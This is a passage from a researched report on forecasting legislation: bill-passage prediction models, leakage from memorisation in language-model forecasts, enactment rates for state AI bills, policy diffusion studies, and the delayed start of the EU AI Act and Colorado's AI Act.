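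That second figure is less impressive than it looks. In 87% of cases the latest text was the original text, because the bill had not advanced. Bills are usually rewritten when somebody is already pushing them through, so the new text partly reflects progress already made. The relevant result for early forecasts is 0.17, which shows real but modest skill. Nay's test ended in January 2015, and the share of bills that pass has fallen since then. He also warns that relationships learned from past data can change without notice.

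The model was more useful for ruling bills out. Congress considered 296 other bills whose titles mentioned the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Many were attempts to repeal or amend it, and all 296 failed. At introduction, the model gave them an average chance of about 3%, against a baseline of 5%.

More data is available on state legislatures. In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle of FiscalNote (2018) used more than a million state bills to predict whether a bill would reach the floor, meaning that the full chamber voted on it or passed it. This is easier to predict than enactment. On average, 41% of bills reached the floor. The researchers built separate models for each chamber. A baseline that always predicted the chamber's more common outcome was right 68% of the time. A model using only the bill's title and short description reached 73%,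 one using only facts about the sponsors reached 76%, and one using only committee assignments and other facts about the bill reached 81%. Combining sponsors, committees and bill facts raised accuracy to 84.6%, and adding the text raised it to 85.9%.

The overall gain of 18 percentage points is large, but the test was easier than Nay's. Eidelman and colleagues divided the bills into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so a model predicting an older bill could learn from newer ones. They also predicted whether a bill would reach the floor, which doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. In both studies, the main predictors at introduction were who backed the bill and which committee had it. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee votes, raised accuracy in the states to 94%, but forecasts made that late give less notice.

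*Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 84% accuracy in predicting the fate of whole bills in several parliaments, but that figure means little without a baseline.

### When a language model remembers the answer

Language models seem to offer a simpler way to predict a bill's fate, since anyone can paste in its description and ask whether it passed. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 congressional bills introduced between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to predict whether the House and the Senate would pass each one. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate.

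They then tested whether the bills were in the model's training data by giving it the first half of each description and asking for the rest. It completed 344 descriptions word for word. When told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330 exactly and predicted the outcomes about as well. The leakage comes from the model's weights, so instructions cannot remove it.

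Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so predicting "no" every time would have been 92.6% and 94.0% accurate. GPT-4o was less accurate than that in both chambers. It may still have identified some of the bills that passed while wrongly predicting that others would, but accuracy alone cannot show whether it did. The model's exact completion of 344 descriptions proves that it had seen those texts, but not that it remembered what happened to each bill.

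In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 99 AI bills whose fate officials had already recorded. Of these, 38 had passed and 61 had failed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. Predicting failure every time scores 0.5. Language models working from the text scored 0.80, and a rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86.

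Adding a dated list of earlier events raised the models' score to 0.89. The whole gain came from the 36% of bills that had such a list, and many of the events came from analyses published after the bill's date, so the score may partly reflect hindsight. A version in which several AI agents discussed each bill reached 0.96, but 64% of the bills were decided before its models finished training. Le and colleagues do not present these scores as a fully controlled forecasting test. The jurisdiction rule is the result worth keeping because it does not depend on a model's memory.

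ForecastBench provides cleaner evidence. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), this benchmark regularly publishes new questions about future events, partly to avoid leakage. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did about as well on it as superforecasters, people with unusually strong records in forecasting contests. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market's prices. So language models can forecast events they have not seen. But ForecastBench mixes sport, economics, elections and policy, and a good overall score does not show that a model can pick out the bills that will pass.

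A forward test on bills would be simple. Forecasters would record a probability for every bill on the day it is introduced, then check which bills had become law when the Congress ended. Federal AI bills alone would provide too little evidence. Le and colleagues searched official records from 2015 to 2026 and found 558 bills with AI in their titles, of which 14 became law. At that rate, only two or three would pass in each two-year Congress, and a forecaster could easily score well by luck. Testing forecasts on state bills, or on federal bills on every subject, would give an answer much sooner.

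### What happens to state AI bills

The federal figure of 14 in 558 is 2.5%, close to the rate for all measures in Congress. Most AI bills pass or fail in the states, where the reported passage rate varies by source.

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, defines "AI-related" broadly. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes study committees, budget items for AI education, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. By that definition, states enacted 99 of about 635 bills in 2024 and, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 144 of 1,208 in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, counts only bills likely to create duties for private companies that build or use AI, leaving out criminal law, elections, education and bills that mention AI in passing. Its report *The State of State AI* lists 210 such bills in 2025, of which 20 had passed,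 though a few still needed a governor's signature.

| What the tracker counts | Bills | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills, 2024 (MultiState) | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| AI-related bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Bills affecting private AI firms, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum) | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| All state bills, to mid-2025 (Quorum) | 130,120 | 15,951 | 12.3% |
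| All state bills, to August 2026 (van Erven) | about 122,600 | about 19,800 | 16.2% |

The two AI trackers' counts of laws in 2025 differ sevenfold, but their passage rates differ by less than three percentage points. AI bills pass about as often as state bills in general, or slightly less often. MultiState puts the rate for all state bills below 15%. Van Erven likewise found that, in the 15 states that enacted the most laws, bills in every broad subject category, including a digital one that covers AI, passed at rates between 20% and 36%. AI's novelty does not seem to have made bills much easier or harder to pass.

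Combining counts from different trackers gives misleading enactment rates. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* counts 386 bills introduced by 20 October 2025, about a third of MultiState's number, so dividing MultiState's 144 laws by the Brookings figure would give an inflated rate of 37%. Counting rules can also distort the rate within a single tracker. MultiState combines New York's paired Assembly and Senate bills when it counts laws but not when it counts introductions, which makes the rate look lower than it is.

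The definition matters more in forecasts of what the laws do. Of MultiState's 144 laws in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to public bodies and 27 imposed no duties. The other 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. A forecast of more than 100 state AI laws in 2025 would have been right, but a forecast of 100 laws regulating AI companies would have been about four times the actual number. A forecast for a single bill can go wrong in the same way. Texas's HB 149 passed, but only after legislators had removed many of its duties on private firms.

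More recent counts suggest a slight slowdown. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The 2025 total was 159 by the end of the year, so the same seasonal pattern would give about 143 for 2026. The laws came from 29 states, down from 39 a year earlier. Brennen thinks federal efforts to block state AI laws may explain part of the decline, though several large legislatures, including California's, had not yet finished their sessions.

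Narrower groups of bills can be useful reference classes if they are large enough. States introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14, most of which built on laws that California and New York had passed the year before. That success rate is ordinary, even though the subject was unusually popular. There are too few bills on frontier AI safety for a success rate to mean much. The Future of Privacy Forum lists such bills in five states in 2025, and two of them, California's and New York's, became law that year. Illinois legislators passed one in 2026. California's law came a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that SB 1047 would fail could still have been wrong about whether the state would soon regulate frontier AI.

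### Text that travels in other bills

All these rates are calculated as if each bill were a single text that either passes or fails, which is often untrue in Congress. H.R. 3590, introduced in 2009, was a short bill about housing tax rules for members of the armed forces. Senators replaced its contents, and it became the 906-page Affordable Care Act. H.R. 34, a bill of about 30 pages on tsunami warnings, became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act, a law on medical research. Nay's model gave H.R. 3590 a 23% chance at introduction, nearly five times the baseline. That forecast looks good because the bill became law, but it was made for the original housing text.

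A bill can also become law as part of another bill. Legislators attach smaller bills to "must-pass" bills, which Congress thinks it cannot let fail. The usual example is the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, and government funding bills are another. In March 2020 members of the House introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research. The bill never received a vote of its own, but its text became law on 1 January 2021 inside the defence act, so a database that tracks bills by number records it as a failure.

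States do this as well. New York's S 3008, part of the state budget, contains both safety rules for AI companions and a duty to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. It counts as one law in a tally of bills, though it creates two sets of obligations for companies.

Combining bills into larger ones helps explain why Congress seems to do less and less. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Congress in the 1950s passed about 900 laws averaging 2.5 pages, and one in the 1990s passed about 400 averaging 19.1 pages. Total pages therefore more than tripled, which an enactment rate does not show.

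Because a proposal can become law as part of another bill, forecasters can estimate the chance that the provision passes instead of the chance that its original bill does. Suppose that a proposal has a 1% chance of passing alone, that a defence act has a 95% chance of passing, and that there is a 10% chance negotiators will include the proposal in the act. The proposal then has about a 10% chance of becoming law, ten times its chance of passing alone. Nobody has a good base rate for the chance of inclusion, because it depends on private bargaining among a few committee leaders and on what they want in return.

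A bill that is sure to pass may still lose some of its provisions. Brennen recounts that in 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed putting a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Senate took the moratorium out and passed the rest. A single forecast for the whole bill would therefore have been wrong about either the moratorium or the rest.

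### Brussels: whether is easy, when and what are hard

In the EU, a forecast that a bill won't pass is usually wrong. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a single text, and they do so for most proposals. With few exceptions, only the European Commission may propose laws, and it first consults governments and companies and assesses the likely effects. Most weak ideas are dropped before they become formal proposals. In the US, members of Congress can introduce bills themselves, so weak ideas get a bill number and count against the enactment rate.

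Not all European Commission proposals become law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it had proposed in September 2022, and a long-stalled regulation on electronic privacy, which it had proposed eight years earlier. Of the two AI-specific laws it proposed in 2021 and 2022, only the AI Act passed.

The date of a bill's adoption is harder to predict. In the European Parliament's 2014 to 2019 term, about nine in ten laws passed at first reading, so negotiators settled the text before Parliament or the Council had formally rejected the other's version. Those laws took about 18 months on average from proposal to adoption, while laws that needed a second reading took more than three years, and the overall average was about 20 months. A forecaster who applied that overall average to the AI Act, proposed in April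 2021, would have expected adoption in December 2022. The Council gave its final approval 17 months later, on 21 May 2024.

Even similar laws would have given different adoption dates for the AI Act. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, took 22 months, which points to February 2023. The General Data Protection Regulation took 51 months, which points to July 2025. Both were large, contested laws about technology, and the AI Act's 37 months fell between them. A sensible forecast in 2021 would have given high odds of adoption and a range of more than two years for the date.

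A bill's content changes most of all. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned four kinds of AI practice. The adopted Act banned eight and added rules for general-purpose models. A forecaster reading the proposal in 2021 could have correctly predicted that it would pass and still have given an AI developer bad advice about what the law would require.

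## Do laws spread from one jurisdiction to another in a predictable way?

A bill's chances also depend on what other governments have already done. Once one state has passed a law, legislators elsewhere can see that such a law can pass, lobbyists can propose the same text in other states, and companies that already comply have less reason to resist. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, meaning that a policy spreads because one jurisdiction's choice affects another's. They have studied it mostly in the American states, where fifty legislatures face similar choices.

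### Leaders, followers and the S-shaped curve

Research on how laws spread between states began with Jack Walker, who ran an internship programme in Michigan's capital and noticed how often lawmakers asked officials whether other states had set a precedent (Baumgartner 2006). For *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), Walker scored each state on how early it had adopted 88 programmes and found that richer states tended to adopt them sooner. According to *Walker* on Wikisum, an archive of student notes, he pictured the process as a tree in which a few leading states copy and compete with one another, and the rest follow the leader in their own region.

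A forecaster can't rely only on watching Walker's leaders, because being early with one law is a poor guide to being early with another. *Innovation in the States* (Gray, 1973) ranked 48 states by when they adopted each of twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights. Of the 66 pairs of laws, only 11 had a rank correlation of 0.50 or more, and 16 had a negative one. New York and California tied for first overall, yet each had failed to adopt one of the twelve. South Dakota came last overall but was among the first ten states to adopt one law. Only the three civil rights laws had consistent leaders, with an average correlation of 0.67. Those laws were close in subject and spread in the same decades, so a state's record on privacy may help predict its plans for AI, though its record on schools probably won't.

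Gray also modelled the speed of adoption. When few states have a law, there are few examples to follow, and when most have it, few are left to adopt. Adoptions therefore start slowly, speed up and tail off, which gives the running total an S shape. In the model, A is the share of states that already have the law, L is the share that will ever adopt it, and b measures how strongly adopters influence the others:

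Share of states adopting next year = b × A × (L − A)

The model explained at least 93.8% of the variation for every law, but a high figure is expected because each year's running total is always close to the previous year's. Adding the interaction between adopters and non-adopters improved the fit significantly over a straight-line model for only six of the twelve laws, none of them civil rights laws.

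The curve is also hardest to use early on, when a forecaster most needs it, because L is difficult to estimate until adoptions begin to slow. Gray's estimates, made with most of the data in hand, ranged from 39% of states for fair housing laws to an impossible 149% for merit systems in welfare departments. If five of fifty states have adopted a law, the model predicts one more adoption in about four years using Gray's values for compulsory schooling, but about two more in the next year using those for old-age assistance.

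Outside events can disrupt the usual curve of adoption. Eighteen states passed pensions for poor mothers in 1913, when these laws had only begun to spread. The Progressive Party had done well in those states, averaging 15.2% of the vote in the last election for governor before 1913, compared with 6.5% in the states that adopted pensions later.

### The chance that one state adopts this year

Gray's model predicts how many states will adopt a law but not which ones. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, supplied a method for that, called event history analysis. It treats each state without the law as a separate case in each year, and estimates the annual hazard of adoption. A state leaves the data once it adopts. The hazard depends on the state's own traits and on its neighbours:

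Annual hazard = Φ(a + b × own traits + c × number of neighbours that have adopted)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Berry and Berry estimated a, b and c from about 900 state-years between 1964 and 1986, and states adopted a lottery in only 3% of them. The traits included income, the state's finances, the share of religious fundamentalists and the timing of elections for governor. For a state with average traits in an election year, the sum in brackets is about −2.22, plus 0.25 for each neighbour with a lottery. Two such neighbours raise it to −1.72, which Φ converts to 4.2%.

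| Neighbours with a lottery | Hazard in the year after an election | Hazard in an election year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% |

In this model, the number of neighbouring states with lotteries and the timing of elections both strongly affect a state's chance of adopting a lottery. A state with six lottery neighbours just after an election is less likely to adopt one than a state with four in an election year. Berry and Berry fitted the model to the same adoptions they used to judge it, so their results show that it describes past adoptions well, but not that it would have predicted later ones.

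Lottery laws are also unusually likely to spread between neighbouring states, because people can drive across a state line to buy a ticket and their home state loses the revenue, whereas few people would cross a border to use a chatbot. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated that kind of competition from other reasons laws spread. They studied antismoking rules adopted by the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones, and gave way to coercion by state governments. They also found that imitation faded sooner than the other effects.

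These mechanisms imply different forecasts. Learning takes time because lawmakers have to see how the first law works, whereas coercion can move many jurisdictions at once. In Gray's data, nine states had merit systems for welfare staff before the federal Social Security Act of 1935, 32 more set them up afterwards, and the last seven did so when Washington made them a condition of federal funding.

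*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) applied a hazard model to 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was adoption by nearby states. Since then, it has been adoption by states under the same party's control. On a common scale, the effect in the 2010s was 0.64 for shared party control, 0.48 for similar voting in presidential elections and 0.42 for distance. *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, which covers 556 policies, also found that geography has become less important. A review of many earlier studies, summarised in Policy & Politics' *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* (2021), found that both nearness and ideological similarity raise the chance of adoption.

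DellaVigna and Kim also provide a usable base rate. A state's average chance of adopting a given policy in a given year rose from about 3% in the early decades of their data to 5% recently. More policies now reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that reaches more than 20 has not grown.

### Two technology laws, year by year

Laws on data breaches and on consumer privacy are the closest American precedents for state AI laws. California started both.

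In 2002 California passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The table counts later laws of this kind by year of enactment, excluding those that applied only to public bodies. Other lists differ by one or two states in some years.

| Year | States passing a breach law | Total | Share of remaining states that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | California | 1 | – |
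| 2003–04 | None | 1 | 0% |
| 2005 | 21 states | 22 | 43% |
| 2006 | 12 states | 34 | 43% |
| 2007 | 4 states | 38 | 25% |
| 2008 | 6 states | 44 | 50% |
| 2009 | Missouri | 45 | 17% |
| 2010 | Mississippi | 46 | 20% |
| 2011–13 | None | 46 | 0% |
| 2014 | Kentucky | 47 | 25% |
| 2015–16 | None | 47 | 0% |
| 2017 | New Mexico | 48 | 33% |
| 2018 | South Dakota, Alabama | 50 | 100% |

The first five states to adopt data breach notification laws were California and then, in the spring of 2005, Arkansas, North Dakota, Montana and Georgia. A forecaster in early May 2005 could have seen that both Republican and Democratic politicians were passing these laws, and that only two of the five states shared a border. Both facts suggested that the laws could spread nationwide, and they did. But the early pace was a poor guide to how fast they would spread. Four states had followed California in a little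 over two years, which meant that each state without a law had about a 3.5% chance of adopting one in a given year. That rate implied roughly one more law by the end of 2005, but 17 more passed.

California's breach notification law helped cause the surge in similar laws elsewhere. Only California required such notices, so in February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People in other states then asked why nobody had told them. The notices gave other states evidence for copying the law, though a forecaster could hardly have known when a large enough breach would come.

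Comprehensive privacy laws give people rights over the data that companies hold on them, such as the right to see or delete it. These laws have spread more slowly and have not reached most states.

| Year | States passing a comprehensive privacy law | Total | Share of remaining states that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 | – |
| 2019–20 | None | 1 | 0% |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 | 4% |
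| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 | 4% |
| 2023 | Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Montana, Texas, Oregon, Delaware | 12 | 16% |
| 2024 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island | 19 | 18% |
| 2025 | None | 19 | 0% |

The table omits Florida's 2023 law, which covers mainly very large companies. In early 2026, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that privacy bills were advancing in Maine, Massachusetts and Oklahoma.

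After the fifth law, in May 2022, the past pace suggested that about two more states would pass one in 2023 and 2024. DellaVigna and Kim's rate of 5% a year would have given four or five, but fourteen did. A forecaster who then adjusted to the new pace would have expected about five more in 2025, and there were none. If each of the 31 remaining states had decided independently at the 2023–24 rate, the chance of a year with no new laws would have been about 0.3%. State decisions are plainly not independent, so the range around any such forecast should be much wider than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

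Party control would have misled the forecaster too. Democrats ran four of the first five states, so the pattern DellaVigna and Kim found suggested that more Democratic states would follow. Yet five of the next seven laws came from states that Republicans ran, and over the next fourteen the two parties were almost even. This is probably because most later states started from Virginia's law, which business groups found easier to accept than California's. Virginia had built its law on a bill that failed in Washington State. None of the later states created a dedicated privacy agency like California's. A forecast that California's privacy law would spread was therefore good on whether states would legislate but poor on what they would enact.

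### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two, even if no foreign government acts. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. A forecaster has to treat the two forms separately, since a company may follow an EU rule in a country that never adopts it.

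The usual evidence on how laws spread is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere. Facebook offered similar privacy controls worldwide, but moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept them out of the law's reach.

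The laws that governments pass seem to support the theory more strongly. Brazil passed a law much like the GDPR in 2018. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who keeps the standard count, found 76 countries with data privacy laws in 2011, 120 at the start of 2017 and 162 in early 2023. Countries were therefore adopting them at a rate of seven or eight a year before the GDPR took effect and about seven a year afterwards. The GDPR's effect on the content of new laws is clearer than its effect on how many countries passed them. Earlier EU privacy rules, in force since the 1990s, had probably influenced many of the first 120.

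The EU also rewards countries for imitating its data protection law by letting personal data flow freely to those whose protection it judges adequate. Japan added special rules for European data to win an adequacy decision in 2019. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable benefit, which is a good reason to expect less copying.

### Testing the prediction for AI

In 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's rules. They thought the de facto form was especially likely among large American technology companies selling systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants.

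The de jure half can be checked against what governments have done since.

| Jurisdiction | What happened | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Framework act passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Partial: extra duties for "high-impact" AI and labels for generative AI, but no list of banned uses |
| Japan | AI promotion act passed May 2025 | Slight: no risk levels and no fines |
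| Kazakhstan | AI law signed November 2025 | Close in structure: risk levels and banned uses |
| Vietnam | AI law passed December 2025 | Close in structure: duties that rise with risk |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not by the end of 2025 | Close in structure: risk levels and banned uses |
| Canada | Bill introduced in 2022 died in January 2025 | Partial: duties for "high-impact" systems |
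| United Kingdom | No general AI statute by December 2026 | None |
| United States | No comprehensive federal statute by December 2026 | None at federal level |

Siegmann and Anderljung were right that parts of the EU's regime would spread, though a prediction that vague is easy to fulfil. Risk-based sorting of AI systems has spread, but penalties on the EU's scale have not. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the AI Act allows up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. None of the larger economies in the table had enacted anything as strict as the EU's law. A 2022 prediction that the AI Act would spread as the GDPR did would have been wrong about Japan, Britain and Canada, and at best early about Brazil.

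De facto spread, in which companies apply EU rules outside Europe, remains mostly untested because the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems before they applied. The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. Most leading American developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta had already said in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. If developers can leave Europe out of a release, they have less need to apply its rules everywhere.

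### Frontier AI laws in the American states

In the United States, the clearest case of one AI law shaping another is California's influence on New York. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, and the two texts took different approaches. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, New York's governor then signed RAISE on condition that legislators would amend it to be nearly identical to California's law. California therefore affected the content of New York's law, but New York's legislators had already decided to have one.

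Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "Sacramento effect", after California's capital, and list similar bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah in early 2026. The Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text, while most of the others added something, such as outside audits or plans to protect children. Legislators have passed such bills in California, New York and Illinois, which all have Democratic governors and legislatures, as DellaVigna and Kim's findings would predict. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah show that interest extends beyond Democratic-led states. With so few laws passed, the record of privacy legislation is a reason not to infer much from the party of the first adopters. Early laws also don't always spread, and no other state has copied Colorado's 2024 act on AI discrimination.

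Study committees might offer an earlier signal. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up a committee to study AI and that 18 of those had published a report. It cites research by Parinandi and colleagues showing that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may not have caused the laws, since states already inclined to regulate are probably the ones that appoint committees. Forecasters can still use the signal as long as the correlation holds. But most states have set up committees, so having one no longer helps much in predicting which states will pass laws.

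Guidance on AI in schools provides more detailed evidence about influence, because the documents name their sources. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) traced 5,351 references in guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. The guidance isn't binding, and education departments can issue it without a vote, so it should spread more easily than a statute. Of the 36 jurisdictions, 21 cited at least one other state, for a total of 61 citations between states. But 53 of those only pointed readers to another state's work. In the other eight, the citing state borrowed something specific, as when North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington State's model for how students should use AI.

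Publishing early helped states attract citations but did not guarantee them. Oregon, Washington and North Carolina published early and became the most cited, but only four other states cited California, the second to publish. States in the same region were no more alike in their sources than distant ones, and Memon and colleagues found no significant partisan pattern in how the documents treated equity and responsible use. Neither region nor party would have helped a forecaster much.

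The documents still resemble one another, largely because they draw on the same sources outside state government. TeachAI, an initiative that publishes model guidance for schools, appears in 28 of the 36. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Twenty-nine jurisdictions also cite the main federal student privacy law.

### Why similar laws need not have been copied

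Two states can produce matching texts without looking at each other's if both follow the same template. Gilardi (2016) separates convergence, in which policies become more alike, from diffusion, in which one government's choice affects another's. Similar problems can also lead to similar rules. In 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Canada's government adopted a directive that sorted its own automated decision systems into four levels of impact. A country that now sorts AI by risk may have borrowed the idea from the EU, Canada or ordinary product safety law.

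The order in which states adopt a law is not enough to show whether they influenced one another. The political scientist Robert Eyestone argued that two similar policies available at the same time should pass through the states in roughly the same order whether or not such influence exists (quoted in Wikisum). The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) noted that smaller states began passing rules on AI in health care in 2026, and took this as a sign that they were adopting the early movers' frameworks. That may be right, but the states could also have acted in that order independently because they were worried about the same insurers' software.

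Policies based on the same idea do not always become more alike. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared the public lists that governments keep of the AI systems they use, using records from 72 countries. The lists shared a basic set of descriptive fields, but lists launched at about the same time were not significantly more alike, and the lists did not cluster clearly by region. They argue that identifying how a policy spread requires evidence of contact, such as a borrowed template, technical help or officials' accounts of their choices.

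The forecast depends on why states' laws resemble one another. If states copy one another, each new law raises the chance of the next, and a governor's veto in a leading state can slow the rest. If they are responding to the same scandal or model bill, a veto in one state changes little elsewhere, and adoptions can stop together when the pressure fades. New York's condition for signing RAISE is direct evidence that one state influenced another. For most other AI laws, the best clue to the cause is whether the wording matches an earlier statute or a template that both states had.

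## Do technology laws take effect on schedule, and do they last?

Passing an AI law, whether copied or original, does not guarantee that its duties will begin on schedule. Someone who correctly predicted that the EU would adopt the AI Act by mid-2024 could have read in it that its strictest rules would start on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing that date came into force six days before it, so those rules still bind nobody.

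### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages after that. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems that do sensitive jobs, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or systems built into products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

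Companies can show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that the EU recognises. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the first standard came out only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Some member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. By spring 2025, the state of the standards already gave good reason to doubt the August 2026 date.

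The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, eight months after the proposal. A forecaster who applied the usual 18 months for a law agreed at first reading would have expected it in May 2027, long after the August deadline. Supporters of a postponement have a reason to hurry, because it is of little use once the deadline has passed.

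| Duty | First date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models, and most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI or seeing a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
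| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Three of the seven duties dated in the original Act kept their dates, and a fourth kept its date for new systems. The headline that the EU had delayed its AI Act was therefore misleading, and the law firm Steptoe stressed that the general transparency duties still began in August 2026. But the three duties that moved include the high-risk rules, the core of the Act and the part companies expected to cost them most.

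The delay also exempts more systems. A high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the amended text, if one unit is sold in time, the same exemption applies to every later unit of that model. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it has to only if its design changes significantly. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

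Legislators also changed some of the Act's content. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Legislators also gave the Commission's AI Office new powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties. A forecast that the EU would only weaken the Act would have missed these powers and the new ban.

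*EU AI Act implementation*, an article by public policy professor Philip Haynes for the AI research project ALFIE, describes the politics behind the package. Arba Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament, championed it as a way to cut bureaucracy and help start-ups, while her colleague Michael McNamara pressed for the ban on intimate images. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Large technology companies lobbied for more time, and some civil society groups called the change a retreat from hard-won rights.

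Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the package from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment gave Brussels more time without fixing this. If she is right, the same companies will make the same complaints in 2027, and the December 2027 date could be postponed again even though it is written into law.

### Colorado's law that never began

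Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act on 17 May 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Polis had reservations and urged legislators to improve the law before it took effect, so the start date was already in doubt when he signed it.

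An attempt to revise Colorado's 2024 AI Act failed in spring 2025. In a special session that August, legislators delayed its start to 30 June 2026 (CAID, *State Spotlight*, 2026). In October, Governor Polis convened a working group that included consumer groups, hospitals and technology companies, and in March 2026 the group unanimously proposed replacing the Act. Legislators passed a replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

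After a federal lawsuit against the 2024 Act, Colorado's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. Even if it starts on time, companies' first duties will begin more than two and a half years after the 2024 Act was signed.

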